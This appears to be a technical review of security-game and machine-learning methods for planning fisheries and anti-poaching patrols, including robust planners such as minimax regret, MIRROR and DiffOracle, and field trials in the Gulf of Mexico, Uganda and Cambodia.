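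Ignoring the delay can also badly distort the SUQR weights. Suppose fishers respond to the previous round's patrols while the agency alternates between A and B. Fishers will then go wherever the boat is, and an analyst who compares their trips with current coverage will conclude that patrols attract them. When Fang and colleagues combine planning with Bayesian updating of fisher types, they avoid this error by comparing each attack with the previous round's coverage. With FixedSequence, they also wait several rounds before revising the cycle, because an unfinished cycle may do badly.

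The best field evidence of a delayed response comes from poaching. In *Game Theory on the Ground*, Xu, Perrault and colleagues (2020) used ranger records from 2010 to 2016 for two national parks in Uganda, divided into cells of one square kilometre. They modelled the chance of finding illegal activity in a cell using its general attractiveness to poachers, current patrol effort and past patrol effort. More past effort was associated with less poaching at every time scale they tried. In Queen Elizabeth National Park, an increase of one standard deviation in the previous month's effort lowered the odds of finding poaching by about 15 per cent. An increase of one standard deviation in a year's effort lowered the odds for the following year by about 26 per cent.

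These results support the idea that offenders respond to earlier patrols, but they can't be used to estimate the α weights. Each model includes only one past period, so it cannot separate the effect of last month from that of the month before. It also cannot isolate α0, because current effort both deters poachers and helps rangers find snares, and the model has a single coefficient for both effects. The exact figures also need some caution, because some estimates for the two parks, Queen Elizabeth and Murchison Falls, match in odd ways. The year-to-year coefficient on past effort is −0.306 in both parks. The coefficient from one three-month period to the next is −0.162 in Murchison Falls, which is much closer to Queen Elizabeth's month-to-month coefficient (−0.165) than to its three-month one (−0.077).

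Xu and colleagues suspect that poachers learn about patrols mainly by losing snares. In the Queen Elizabeth records, only 111 of 89,491 patrol observations were direct sightings of poachers. When the team replaced past patrol effort with past finds of illegal activity, most coefficients became stronger, and the year-to-year reduction in the odds rose to about 40 per cent. Part of that change may be an artefact, because the model estimates an average level for each cell. With only seven years of data, a year with unusually many finds raises that average and makes the other years look low by comparison. But if the explanation about snares is right, a fishing crew's knowledge of patrols depends on its own losses, and crews that the Coast Guard rarely meets would learn very slowly.

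Later models assume a fixed delay. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security*, Xu, Perrault and colleagues (2021) let poachers respond to the previous period's patrols in the same cell and neighbouring ones. They mention that adding more past periods would represent a longer memory. The forecasting model in *Generative AI Against Poaching*, by Kong, Wang and colleagues (2025), uses last month's patrol effort as one of its inputs. On average, it predicted poaching in the two Ugandan parks better than six other methods. Neither team tested whether one month is the right delay. The repeated games that Kar and colleagues ran with human players cannot show which delay is right, because the players' map always showed the current coverage.

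### Fishers who see the cycle coming

Even after 50 identical cycles, a fisher in this model still expects the next patrol to resemble the recent ones. A fisher who noticed the cycle could predict the next patrol and would do as well as one who observes it, so the last column of the cycle table gives the result for him. Against such fishers, the cycle A, B loses 5.5 a trip. If the other fishers respond to the previous round as planned, this cycle does worse than the constant patrol once fishers who have noticed the pattern make about 42 per cent of trips.

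A field experiment in Chile suggests that offenders can learn a simple timetable within weeks. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) studied market vendors who sold hake during the annual September ban. The fisheries authority agreed to randomise its inspections, which covered 83 groups of vendors and left others as a control. Inspectors visited 39 of the groups on a regular weekly schedule and the other 44 on varying days. Vendors caught with illegal hake lost the fish and faced a fine of US$200, about two weeks' earnings. Surveyors posing as shoppers checked whether they could still buy hake.

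Unpredictable inspections reduced the availability of hake by 19 percentage points, and predictable ones reduced it by 6. The 6-point reduction was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two was. Each group of vendors moves between several markets during the week, and groups that were always inspected at the same market on the same weekday sold more hake at their other stops. This comparison is weaker evidence because the authority chose which markets to inspect.

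Fishing crews should find a patrol cycle harder to learn than the vendors found their inspection schedule. The vendors saw every inspection of their own stalls, and the weekly schedule repeated about four times in the month. A crew facing monthly rounds would need at least two months to see the shortest cycle once, and would have to estimate the odds of meeting a patrol at each ground from a few encounters. But the agency would repeat the same cycle for years, and crews can talk to each other. In *Strategic Play By Resource-Bounded Agents in Security Games*, simulated rangers and poachers with enough memory learn to play a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. If real crews learn in a similar way, the gain from a fixed cycle will eventually disappear.

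*Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025) recommends randomised patrols because poachers can learn to evade predictable ones. Randomising the order of the rounds would remove the pattern in a cycle, but it would also remove the gain from the delay. In the two-ground example, suppose the agency independently chooses in each round to put all the coverage on A with probability 0.75 and on B otherwise. A fisher who responds to the previous round then learns nothing about the current one, and the defender loses 2 a trip, the same as with the constant patrol. The agency gains from the delay only if it knows something about the next patrol that the fishers don't.

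### Cycles made of real routes

Both planners let the defender send each guard to any target, so their plans may include coverage that no boat can achieve. An agency whose boats have limited routes can still use cycles if it builds them from trips the boats can make.

In the earlier example with three equally rich grounds, the boat visits either grounds 1 and 2 or grounds 2 and 3. Under the best constant patrol, a perfectly rational fisher earns 1 a trip. Suppose the agency instead patrols grounds 1 and 2 throughout one round and grounds 2 and 3 throughout the next. A fisher who responds to the previous round then always goes to the ground that was unpatrolled in that round, where the boat is now, and loses 2 on every trip.

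For a large grid, a planner would have to find achievable coverage for all rounds of the cycle together, because changing the coverage in one round also changes where fishers go in the next. Applying MIDAS's correction for a single patrol to each round separately would not be enough.

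## Robustness when the behaviour model itself may be wrong

COmPASS and MIDAS assume that every fisher on their list follows the SUQR formula with exactly known weights. In the laboratory, however, the best-fitting weights changed with the players and the number of gates. According to *Robust resource allocation in security games and ensemble modeling of adversary behavior* (2015), even COBRA and MATCH, which were meant to avoid a behaviour model, implicitly contain a weak one that may not match how people behave. Several later designs therefore include uncertainty about the model in their calculations.

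### An interval for each ground's attack score

In *Conquering Adversary Behavioral Uncertainty in Security Games* (2016), Nguyen, Sinha and Tambe propose a single model for all fishers, with an interval around each of its predictions. They object to both earlier ways of handling a mix of fisher types. Averaging over the types requires enough data to estimate how common each one is. Planning for the worst type requires enough data to fit each type's weights, and they consider the resulting patrols overly conservative.

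Call Fₜ the attack score of ground t, the exponential that SUQR uses to work out the probability of a trip there. The agency knows only a lower limit Lₜ and an upper limit Hₜ for each score, both of which may depend on coverage, and it solves

max over x of min over F of Σₜ (Fₜ / Σₛ Fₛ)·Uᵈₜ(xₜ), with Lₜ(xₜ) ≤ Fₜ ≤ Hₜ(xₜ)

One way to get the limits is to give each SUQR weight a range. Suppose the coverage weight could be anywhere from −9.85, the wary fisher's value, to −2, the bold fisher's. The upper limit is about 110 times the lower one at 60 per cent coverage, but less than twice as large at 8 per cent, the highest average in the COmPASS test. The reward weight probably matters more for an agency with so few boats. Raising it from 0.37, the value for online players, to 0.54, the value for intelligence experts, multiplies the odds of choosing a ground worth 10 over one worth 1 by about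 4.6.

Nguyen and colleagues find the worst scores for a given patrol with a linear program. They replace the scores with the trip probabilities yₜ and one extra variable, z, which is 1 divided by the sum of the scores, so the limits become Lₜ·z ≤ yₜ ≤ Hₜ·z. In the solution, scores are at their upper limits on the grounds where the defender does worst and at their lower limits on the others. The dual of this program is a maximisation, so they can merge it with the choice of patrol. They then use a binary search and straight-line approximations, as MIDAS does, and the result is within order ε + 1/K of the best possible guarantee. The paper reports no experiments.

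The method can be more conservative than the one its paper criticises, because it lets each ground's score vary independently. In the two-ground example, a patrol with coverage of 0.56 on A and 0.24 on B loses at most 2.26 a trip, whether the fisher is wary or bold. With intervals that cover both types, the worst-case loss is 2.37, which comes from an imaginary fisher who responds to coverage as the bold one does at A and as the wary one does at B.

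The intervals also have to be fairly narrow for the model to be worth using. Suppose the agency believes all fishers are wary but knows each attack score only to within a factor of about two in either direction. The odds of a trip to A could then be four times what the model predicts, which is enough to make 0.6 and 0.2 the best patrol again. With a factor of 1.5, the guaranteed loss is 1.99, hardly better than the 2 the agency could guarantee without a model.

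### Minimax regret

The maximin patrol, 0.6 on A and 0.2 on B, loses 2 a trip to either fisher. The best patrols against the wary and the bold fisher lose 1.93 and 1.31, so the maximin patrol falls short of them by 0.07 and 0.69. This shortfall is called regret. In terms of the defender's expected utility F(x, w),

regret(x, w) = max over x′ of F(x′, w) − F(x, w)

A minimax regret planner chooses the patrol that minimizes the largest regret over all types in the uncertainty set. More coverage on A raises the regret against the wary fisher and lowers it against the bold one, so the best patrol makes the two regrets equal.

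| Patrol | Coverage on A | Coverage on B | Regret, wary fisher | Regret, bold fisher | Larger of the two losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best against the wary fisher | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.95 | 2.26 |
| Maximin over both types | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.69 | 2.00 |
| Best average, equal numbers of each | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 2.22 |
| Minimax regret | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 2.28 |
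| Best against the bold fisher | 0.80 | 0 | 1.06 | 0 | 2.99 |

Compared with maximin, the minimax regret patrol halves the worst regret, from 0.69 to 0.35. It loses 0.28 more per trip to the wary fisher and 0.33 less to the bold one, so it does better on average if bold fishers make more than about 46 per cent of trips.

Minimax regret does not require an estimate of that percentage. *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012) calls it the most natural criterion for players who have no probabilities for each other's types. *A Stackelberg Model for Hybridization in Cryptography* (2026) considers the same choice of criterion for a defender who picks encryption algorithms at random without knowing the attacker's budget. The argument for regret is again that worst-case planning may be more cautious than necessary, while a low-regret strategy stays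 close to optimal at every plausible budget.

That argument is weaker for a fishery close to collapse, where a bad season matters more than a missed opportunity. Minimax regret is also sensitive to extreme types, though differently from maximin. Suppose the agency adds a third fisher who ignores patrols, with a coverage weight of 0. The maximin patrol stays at 0.6 and 0.2. But the agency could do very well against this fisher by guarding only A, so adding him moves the minimax regret patrol to about 0.72 and 0.08, and the loss to the wary fisher rises to about 2.57. A planner who used minimax regret with the extreme types that COmPASS can fit to single trips could leave B almost unguarded because of one odd trip.

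ARROW is a method for green security games with uncertain payoffs. As De Nittis and Trovò describe it, the agency gives an interval for each payoff, assumes a behaviour model and treats the game as zero-sum. ARROW then minimises the largest regret over all payoffs in the intervals. This would suit the uncertain payoffs in the Gulf.

### MIRROR: regret over several months

Xu and colleagues extend minimax regret to patrols that affect later poaching. Their program, MIRROR, assumes that the chance of an attack on cell i in month t is

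logistic(zᵢ + β·aᵢ(t − 1) + η·Σⱼ aⱼ(t − 1))

Here a is patrol effort, the sum runs over neighbouring cells, and the logistic function turns any number into a probability. A negative β means last month's patrols deter poachers, and a positive η means patrols displace some of them into neighbouring cells. The agency knows only a range for zᵢ, the attractiveness of each cell. In the main tests the ranges were up to 3 wide, so the odds of an attack at the top of a range could be about 20 times those at the bottom. The agency aims to have as many animals as possible at the end of the planning period.

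Regret is hard to compute here because every setting of the z's has its own best patrol policy, and the ranges contain infinitely many settings. MIRROR treats the problem as a game between the planner and an imaginary opponent, called nature, who chooses the z's to make the planner's regret as large as possible. It uses a double oracle, a method that starts with a few strategies for each side and adds good replies until neither side can improve:

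1. Find the best mixture of the policies on the planner's list, and nature's best mixture of the settings on its list.
2. Train a new policy to do as well as possible against nature's mixture.
3. Search for a new setting, together with a policy that does much better in it than the planner's current mixture.
4. Add these to the lists and repeat.

Steps 2 and 3 use reinforcement learning, in which a neural network improves by trial and error in a simulator. Step 3 is harder because changing the setting also changes the policy that the planner should have used. MIRROR therefore alternates between updating the setting, updating the policy and updating both. Training often fails to find the best policy. Xu and colleagues noticed that the policy trained for a setting sometimes did worse there than a policy trained for a different setting, so they also add policies trained on slightly altered settings.

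MIRROR provably comes within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret after a finite number of rounds if steps 2 and 3 find exact best replies. The learning used in those steps cannot guarantee exact best replies, and in practice MIRROR stops after ten rounds.

Xu and colleagues compared MIRROR with a random policy, a policy for the middle of each range, and a reinforcement learning method for maximin, which they also tested with regret as its objective. In simulations of 25 to 100 cells, based on data from Queen Elizabeth National Park, MIRROR had the lowest maximum regret in every setting they tried, and its lead grew with longer planning periods. They suggest that 5 to 15 hours of computing would be acceptable, since rangers usually plan once a month.

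MIRROR was almost bound to win this comparison, because its list of policies starts with the alternatives and the score uses the same list of settings and policies that MIRROR optimises over. The true maximum regret could also be higher if the search missed a worse setting. The score also doesn't measure how many animals survive in the worst case, which a maximin planner tries to maximise. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a maximin method should not be expected to do much better on regret than the policy for the middle of the ranges. In the two-ground example, maximin does slightly worse than that policy. The best patrol for a coverage weight halfway between the two fishers' is about 0.61 and 0.19, and its worst regret is 0.63.

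The simulated poachers were probably also much easier to deter than real ones. With the default β of −5, a full patrol cuts the odds of an attack in the next month by more than 99 per cent, whereas in the park's records one standard deviation of extra effort cut them by about 15 per cent. The units of patrol effort differ and the team tried other values of β, but the gap is large.

### DiffOracle: doubting a forecast

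Unlike an interval, a probabilistic forecast distinguishes likely values from unlikely ones. *Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* introduces DiffOracle, a planner that starts from such a forecast and evaluates how badly a patrol could do if the forecast were somewhat wrong.

The forecast comes from a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators. During training, the team adds random noise to a map of recorded poaching in 1,000 small steps, until only noise is left. The network learns to undo these steps. It can then turn pure noise into a new, plausible map, given information such as last month's patrols. Repeating this many times gives a sample of possible months. Unlike a model that predicts each cell separately, a diffusion model can represent poachers who work in either of two valleys but rarely in both.

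The team tested the forecasts on records from Murchison Falls National Park for 2010 to 2021.

| Model | Mean squared error |
| --- | --- |
| Linear regression | 24.40 |
| Gaussian process | 24.21 |
| Diffusion model | 23.46 |

The diffusion model's error is about 4 per cent lower than linear regression's and 3 per cent lower than that of the Gaussian process, a statistical method that also estimates uncertainty. This is a small gain for a much more complicated model. The test also uses only the average of the sampled maps, so it doesn't show whether the model predicts the range of possible months correctly, which is the reason for using a diffusion model.

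DiffOracle measures the error in a forecast by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p is the forecast distribution over attack maps z and τ is the true one, the divergence is

D(τ ‖ p) = Σ τ(z)·log(τ(z) / p(z))

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous quantities. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as the truth puts more probability on things the forecast considered unlikely. Suppose the forecast says that 20 per cent of trips will go to ground A and 80 per cent to B. If the true share for A is 30 per cent, the divergence is 0.03, and if it is 50 per cent, the divergence is 0.22. If something happens that the forecast gave no chance at all, the divergence is infinite. DiffOracle therefore offers no protection against attacks that the model rules out.

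The planner sets a limit ρ on how far the distribution of fishing trips may diverge from the forecast, then chooses the mixture of patrols with the best average result under the worst distribution within that limit. In the two-ground example, suppose fishers respond only to last month's patrols, so the current patrol cannot change the 20 per cent of trips forecast to go to A. An agency that trusts the forecast puts all 0.8 of its coverage on B and expects to lose 0.8 a trip. If half of the trips go to A, it loses 3.5 a trip. While ρ is below about 0.05, the robust patrol also puts 0.8 on B, because even the worst distribution sends less than a third of trips to A. Above that, it switches abruptly to the maximin patrol, with 0.6 on A and 0.2 on B. In DiffOracle's model, extra patrol effort brings diminishing returns, so the change would be more gradual, but the choice of ρ still determines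 how cautious the patrol is.

### The double oracle loop in DiffOracle

DiffOracle also plays the planner against nature, but nature now chooses distributions. It starts with a random patrol and the forecast itself, and then repeats these steps:

1. Draw sample maps from every distribution on nature's list and estimate how each patrol on the planner's list does against each distribution.
2. Solve this small game with a linear program, which gives a mixture of patrols and a mixture of distributions.
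3. Find the patrol that does best against the mixture of distributions, and add it to the planner's list.
4. Find the distribution within the limit that is worst for the mixture of patrols, and add it to nature's list.

The loop ends when neither addition changes the result by much. The worst distribution in step 4 has a simple formula,

τ(z) ∝ p(z)·exp(−γ·U(z))

where U(z) is the defender's average result if map z occurs. A larger ρ corresponds to a larger γ. In the two-ground example with all coverage on B, the defender loses 8 on a trip to A and gains 1 on a trip to B. With γ = 0.1, the formula raises the share of trips to A from 20 to 38 per cent. Sinha's entropic utility weights bad outcomes in the same way.

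Nature has to mix whole distributions because no mixture of individual attack maps could satisfy the limit on KL divergence. In an ordinary double oracle, each item on nature's list would be one attack map, and nature would mix a handful of them. But the diffusion model spreads its probability over a continuous range of maps, so any particular map has probability zero. The divergence between a handful of maps and the model's distribution is therefore infinite.

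DiffOracle avoids this by including on nature's list only distributions that already satisfy the limit. Nature gains nothing by mixing them. Choosing by a fair coin toss between a distribution that sends 10 per cent of trips to A and one that sends 30 per cent is equivalent to choosing one that sends 20 per cent. KL divergence is convex, so a mixture is never further from the forecast than the average of its parts, which means it also satisfies the limit. The new problem therefore has the same best patrols as the original.

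The diffusion model only produces maps from the forecast, so DiffOracle uses twisted sequential Monte Carlo to sample from the worst distribution. It carries many candidate maps through the denoising steps together, nudges them towards maps that hurt the defender, and repeatedly copies the ones that fit the worst distribution and drops the others.

### Patrol results and their limits

The team compared DiffOracle with a planner that treats the diffusion model's forecast as correct, using synthetic data and the Murchison Falls records, with patrol budgets of 1 and 5. They measured regret, the shortfall from the best patrol for the attacks that actually occurred. Across the four comparisons, DiffOracle's average regret was 62 to 74 per cent lower, and its highest regret on the test cases was 59 to 79 per cent lower. DiffOracle doesn't minimise regret directly, so the test is fairer than MIRROR's,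 though the team did choose γ to give low average regret on separate validation data. Performance fell sharply as γ approached zero, which suggests that much of the gain comes from allowing for errors in the forecast. It also fell when γ was too large.

The tests were small, and no rangers carried out the patrols. The synthetic maps had 30 cells and the real ones 20, and there were only 31 real test cases. To build each real map, the team started from a cell with one of that month's highest poaching counts and kept adding the neighbouring cell with the most poaching. An agency could not choose its cells this way in advance. The team used a formula with assumed growth and poaching rates to calculate the number of surviving animals from the patrols and attacks.

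The paper gives no run times, but all methods ran for 30 rounds and used 500 samples to estimate each average. If DiffOracle draws new samples from every distribution on the list in every round, as the paper describes, it performs about 230 million denoising steps. A graphics processor can run many of these steps at once, but the Gulf has 625 cells.

The experiments only loosely match the conditions of the convergence proof. The proof shows that the loop probably ends close to the best answer if the number of samples grows quickly from round to round, by a factor of about 7,000 between the first round and the thirtieth. The experiments used 500 samples in every round, and results stopped improving beyond about 200. The proof also assumes diminishing returns to patrol effort. The formula for surviving animals breaks this assumption wherever a cell's population can fall to zero, because a small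 increase in effort there may save no animals while a larger one saves some.

Where the assumption of diminishing returns holds, it undermines the case for mixing patrols, because a single patrol that puts the mixture's average effort into each cell does at least as well as the mixture against every distribution. Unpredictability is still a good practical reason to mix patrols, but the calculation does not include this benefit because attackers in the paper's model respond only to last month's effort.

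DiffOracle also trains its forecast for accuracy before any planning begins. *Diffusion-DFL* instead trains a diffusion model to improve the decisions based on it. Game-focused learning trained simpler models this way in the eight-target games, and doing so with a diffusion model would be a natural next step for patrols.

### Attackers who corrupt the record

All of these designs treat errors in the model as accidental, but attackers have a reason to mislead an agency that learns from past attacks. *Countering Attacker Data Manipulation in Security Games* (Butler, Nguyen and Sinha, 2021) studies an agency that fits a single quantal response (QR) model, with rationality parameter λ, to all attackers' behaviour. Most attackers behave honestly, but one perfectly rational attacker chooses his attacks during the learning phase to distort the estimate of λ, then exploits the patrol that the agency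 bases on it.

The deceiver can shift the estimate of λ only within a limited range. Maximum likelihood sets λ so that the predicted average value of an attack to the attacker equals the average in the record. In the two-ground example with coverage of 0.4 on each ground, honest fishers with λ = 0.76 make 91 per cent of their trips to A. If the deceiver adds one trip for every four of theirs, the agency estimates λ = 0.32 when he always goes to B and 0.84 when he always goes to A. He can produce any value in between, and Butler and colleagues prove that the possible values always form an interval.

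He would choose 0.32, because the agency then overestimates how many fishers will keep going to A after it increases coverage there. It puts 0.67 on A and 0.13 on B, whereas the best patrol for λ = 0.76 is 0.63 and 0.17. This raises the value of a trip to B for him from 2.15 to 2.35.

The agency defends itself by working backwards from the λ it learned. For any guess at the honest fishers' λ, it can calculate which λ the deceiver would have made it learn. A higher honest λ never leads to a lower learned one, so two binary searches find the lowest and highest honest values that fit the record. These may differ because the deceiver may be able to reach his preferred estimate from several honest values. With few attacks, chance also affects the record, so the agency repeats the searches with different simulated random draws and takes an interval that covers all the results. It then plans for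 the worst λ in that interval. In the team's experiments, this gave the defender significantly higher utility and reduced the deceiver's gains, even when the interval was wide.

The agency has to simulate the deceiver, so it needs to know the payoffs and his share of the attacks. It also has to guess how far ahead he thinks. Butler and colleagues assume he expects a naive agency. A deceiver who expected this defence could plan around it, but they cite evidence that people in experiments rarely reason that many steps ahead.

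The model also leaves out what the attacker loses by deceiving the agency during the learning phase. In the two-ground example, each misleading trip to B earns the deceiver 1 instead of the 4 he could have had at A. He gives up 3 to gain 0.2 on each later trip, so he needs about 15 later trips to make up for each misleading one. A single crew would seldom find this worthwhile, especially if the agency refits its model every quarter. It might be worthwhile for an organisation that runs many boats, such as the cartel suspected of backing crews in the Gulf.

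A fisher who tries to deceive COmPASS with one misleading trip could add an extreme type to its uncertainty set. But as long as the set still contains the honest types, he can only take away the benefit of modelling behaviour, leaving the agency no worse off than with the plain maximin patrol.

### How cautious each design is

| Design | What the agency must supply | What it aims to guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- |
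| Attack-score intervals | A lower and an upper score for each ground | The best worst-case result for any scores within the limits |
| Minimax regret | A range for each uncertain parameter | The smallest worst-case shortfall from the best patrol |
| DiffOracle | A forecast and a limit on its KL divergence from the truth | The best worst-case average over all distributions within the limit |
| Defence against deception | Payoffs, a QR model and the deceiver's share of attacks | The best worst-case result for any λ that fits the record |

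These guarantees hold only if the truth lies within the limits the agency sets. When it lies outside them in the two-ground example, the patrol with 0.6 on A and 0.2 on B still loses at most 2 a trip on average, and the minimax regret patrol loses at most about 2.3. But the patrol that relies on the forecast with a small ρ loses 8 a trip if every fisher goes to A.

Wider limits protect against such surprises but leave less to gain from the model. An agency could choose the limits from its own records by fitting the model to earlier rounds and measuring how far fishers' later choices were from the predictions. DiffOracle's γ was tuned in a similar way on validation data, but 62 monthly maps were available. With only about 30 observed incursions a quarter spread over 625 cells, the Coast Guard would find it hard to tell whether poor predictions were due to a wrong model or to chance.

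## What has been tried at sea and what field tests show

The US Coast Guard tried MIDAS patrols in the Gulf of Mexico for three months in 2014, but there appear to be no published results on incursions, captures or fish stocks. The best field evidence for related methods comes from rangers searching for snares in Uganda and Cambodia. Those tests measured how well a model could predict where rangers would find poaching, not whether patrols reduced it.

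### The Gulf of Mexico trial

According to Brown and colleagues, the Coast Guard began live testing of MIDAS patrols in July 2014. Until September, the program produced six aircraft patrols a week, nearly 80 in all, for an area of 80 by 60 nautical miles off Texas, along the Mexican border. Haskell and colleagues had written that the Coast Guard would test COmPASS, but no separate trial seems to have taken place.

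Accounts differ on whether MIDAS stayed in use after the trial. Soon afterward, the Southern California group described it both as in use and as under review for wider use. Route Fifty's *Advanced game theory goes to work for homeland security* (2016) reported that all the group's applications were still in use, but the only Coast Guard system it named was PROTECT, the port patrol program. In *Stackelberg Security Games* (2018), Sinha, Fang and colleagues, including the group's leader, Milind Tambe, listed MIDAS as a system that the Coast Guard had tested, but described PAWS, the wildlife patrol planner, as part of rangers' operations.

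This suggests that the Coast Guard never adopted MIDAS for regular use, as does the inspector general's recent review of its fisheries work. According to National Fisherman, the review recommended that the service analyse how best to use its available resources, which would be an unlikely recommendation if it already relied on a program to do so.

Three months were too short to show much anyway. Haskell and colleagues had about 30 recorded incursions per quarter. If crews come independently of each other, that number would have to fall to about 16 for the difference between two quarters to be statistically significant. Tambe told Route Fifty that the Gulf software had no weather data, although fishing boats seldom go out in very bad weather. Storms could therefore reduce incursions in a quarter and make the patrols look more effective than they were.

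The trial also differed from the game that MIDAS solves, in which a crew that meets a patrol loses its boat. An aircraft can find a lancha but can't seize it, though flights may still deter crews. Defense Media Network's *Securing the Exclusive Economic Zone (EEZ)* reports that patrols of the sea boundary often include conspicuous flights meant mainly to discourage incursions. If such a flight works, the aircrew may see nothing, so counting sightings would make it look ineffective.

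### Field tests against poachers

PAWS began as a security game, but later versions forecast poaching with machine learning and then plan patrol routes from the forecast. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (Xu, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) reports tests of PAWS in Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda, which covers about 5,000 square kilometres, and Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. Srepok covers 4,300 square kilometres, and its 72 rangers patrol by motorbike.

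The model divided the land into one-square-kilometre cells and forecast where rangers would find signs of poaching. It used features such as rivers, roads, villages and animal density, along with patrol effort in the previous period. As in other poaching records, the main difficulty was that rangers had missed snares, especially in cells they rarely visited.

To deal with this, the team improved a method called iWare-E, which trains several models on different versions of the record. Each version keeps every cell where rangers found poaching but drops cells where they found none and patrolled less than a set distance. One version might use a limit of two kilometres in three months, and another might use five. The method combines the models' predictions, giving more weight to models that do well on data held back from training.

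The team trained the models on three years of records and tested them on the fourth. The table shows averages over three test years for a version based on Gaussian processes. The score, called AUC, is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen cell with recorded poaching above one without. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Site | Records with poaching | Score without iWare-E | Score with iWare-E |
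| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Murchison Falls, Uganda | 14.3% | 0.633 | 0.697 |
| Queen Elizabeth, Uganda | 4.7% | 0.635 | 0.721 |
| Srepok, Cambodia | 0.36% | 0.619 | 0.784 |

These scores are well above chance but far from perfect. The models were tested on the same kind of biased records they were trained on, so a model that had only learned where rangers tend to look could also score well.

A field test can check for this by sending rangers to places with different predicted risks. Two earlier trials in Queen Elizabeth National Park did this only in part. The first lasted a month and had no control group. The second compared high-risk with low-risk areas, but only 9 per cent of the areas counted as high-risk. The new tests used high-, medium- and low-risk groups. Rangers found signs of poaching in 38 cells in Murchison Falls and removed more than 1,000 snares from Srepok in one month. Xu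 and colleagues conclude that the model's predictive power extends "promisingly" to both sites.

Comparing the three risk groups is a fair test of a forecast as long as rangers search equally hard in each, but it doesn't measure deterrence. Although removing a snare may save an animal, the poacher can set another elsewhere, and researchers can't tell from the number of snares found whether he did. To measure deterrence, they would have to assign patrols at random and measure poaching independently of the patrols, as the hake experiment in Chile did for market inspections.

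Xu and colleagues also write that allowing for uncertainty increases snare detection by 30 per cent on average. This figure comes from a calculation, not from the field. If g is the predicted chance of finding poaching in a cell and ν measures the uncertainty of that prediction, their planner gives the cell a value of

g·(1 − β·ν)

where a larger β makes the planner more cautious. The team used this formula both to plan the cautious patrols and to compare them with patrols that ignored uncertainty, so the cautious ones were bound to score at least as well. Rangers might find fewer snares with them. Cautious patrols also avoid places with few records, so the gaps in the data persist, although Xu and colleagues suggest using the same uncertainty scores to decide where to collect more.

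The method could suit the Gulf because lancha crews, like poachers who set snares, leave their gear unattended. They usually set gill nets and long lines and leave them for five or six hours, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Mexican Lancha Threat Overview and Impact Analysis Model Results* (2015). A patrol could search for this gear even when it cannot catch the boat. But it would have only hours to find the gear, whereas rangers may find a snare weeks after a poacher set it.

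### Patrols planned from vessel data

Two recent projects plan fisheries enforcement from data on past activity, without using a game. *A Risk-Driven Maritime Patrol Route Optimization Framework for IUU Fishing Surveillance* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers a part of the Western Pacific about 2,200 kilometres across. Its priority index combines fishing effort estimated from ships' broadcast position signals, satellite radar detections of vessels that were not broadcasting, and records of vessels meeting at sea, where they may transfer illegal catch.

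They then planned routes with an ant colony algorithm, in which many simulated ants build routes one stop at a time. Each ant tends to choose stops that are close by or that earlier ants included in good routes, so the best stretches attract more ants over time. The team designed its version to look for routes that reach all high-priority cells within 72 hours and keep the total distance short.

Over 30 runs, the routes averaged 21,658 kilometres, 7 per cent shorter than those from a simpler ant colony algorithm, and reached every high-priority cell at the default settings. A single ship would need almost 20 days to sail that far at 25 knots. In a test with three ships, the vessels were supposed to stay within 500 kilometres of each other to remain in communication. The planner's routes broke that limit more than 1,100 times per mission, and a separate step had to repair them. Hu and colleagues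 present the work as a basis for further research, not as a validated tool for catching illegal fishers.

The planner treats the task as a vehicle routing problem with time windows, the kind that delivery companies solve. But fishing boats, unlike delivery addresses, can move to avoid a patrol. Crews who noticed that ships always headed for recently busy areas could fish elsewhere until the index reflected their move. The planner also has no reason to randomise routes, because it gives no credit for unpredictability. Its data would probably miss most lanchas, which are hard to spot on radar.

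*Co-producing improvements in enforcement agencies efficiency to tackle illegal fishing* (Gelcich, Donlan and Oyanedel, 2025) describes a tool built with Chile's national fisheries enforcement agency. The tool predicts the risk of illegal fishing from past enforcement records and environmental data, so that inspectors can go where the risk is highest. The paper reports that early use shows the tool's potential, but it gives no figures for inspections or catches and does not discuss whether fishers move in response. Because the tool learns from enforcement records, it may also send inspectors back to the places they already visit.

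### Where deterred crews go

COmPASS and MIDAS allow for fishers moving between grounds, but because SUQR's probabilities add up to 1, every trip that a patrol deters from one ground goes to another in both models, and none is cancelled.

The COmPASS model also leaves out deterrence through heavier penalties. Haskell and colleagues gave every cell the same penalty, which cancels out of the SUQR formula, so in the model the threat of prison would not change how often or where crews fish.

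A simple fix would be to add staying at home as another option with a fixed score. If that score is 0, the wary fisher from the two-ground example, facing coverage of 0.6 on A and 0.2 on B, goes fishing 26 per cent of the time. If the penalty rises from −2 to −10, that falls to 10 per cent, and his remaining trips divide between A and B as before. These percentages are only illustrative, because his weights come from laboratory players who could not choose to stay out of the game. To estimate the score for staying at home, the Coast Guard would need to know how often crews decide against a trip, which its patrols can't observe.

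The 2019 version of PAWS makes the opposite assumption. Its game has a separate poacher for each cell, who either sets snares there or does nothing, so patrols can deter him but can't push him into another cell. MIRROR, a later program that plans for several months, allows for both effects, but only between neighbouring cells. This assumption matters when an agency decides how far to concentrate its patrols. Guarding one rich ground very heavily may achieve little if crews move elsewhere, but it may be the best use of the boats if they give up.

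### Games about budgets and quotas

Other researchers use games to study decisions made before patrols leave port. *Budget allocation and illegal fishing* (Sullens and Fefferman, 2025) adapts the Colonel Blotto game, in which two commanders divide their forces among several battlefields. In the paper's version, conservationists and poachers divide money, other resources and supporters among laws, marine reserves and the local community, and the first side to win over all the supporters wins the game.

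In the model, a side with a weaker start can still win, although in some scenarios the first round matters most. An agency might take this as a reason to spend on public support early, before buying more boats. But the model assumes that nothing succeeds without supporters, so its results aren't evidence that winning public support works better than patrolling.

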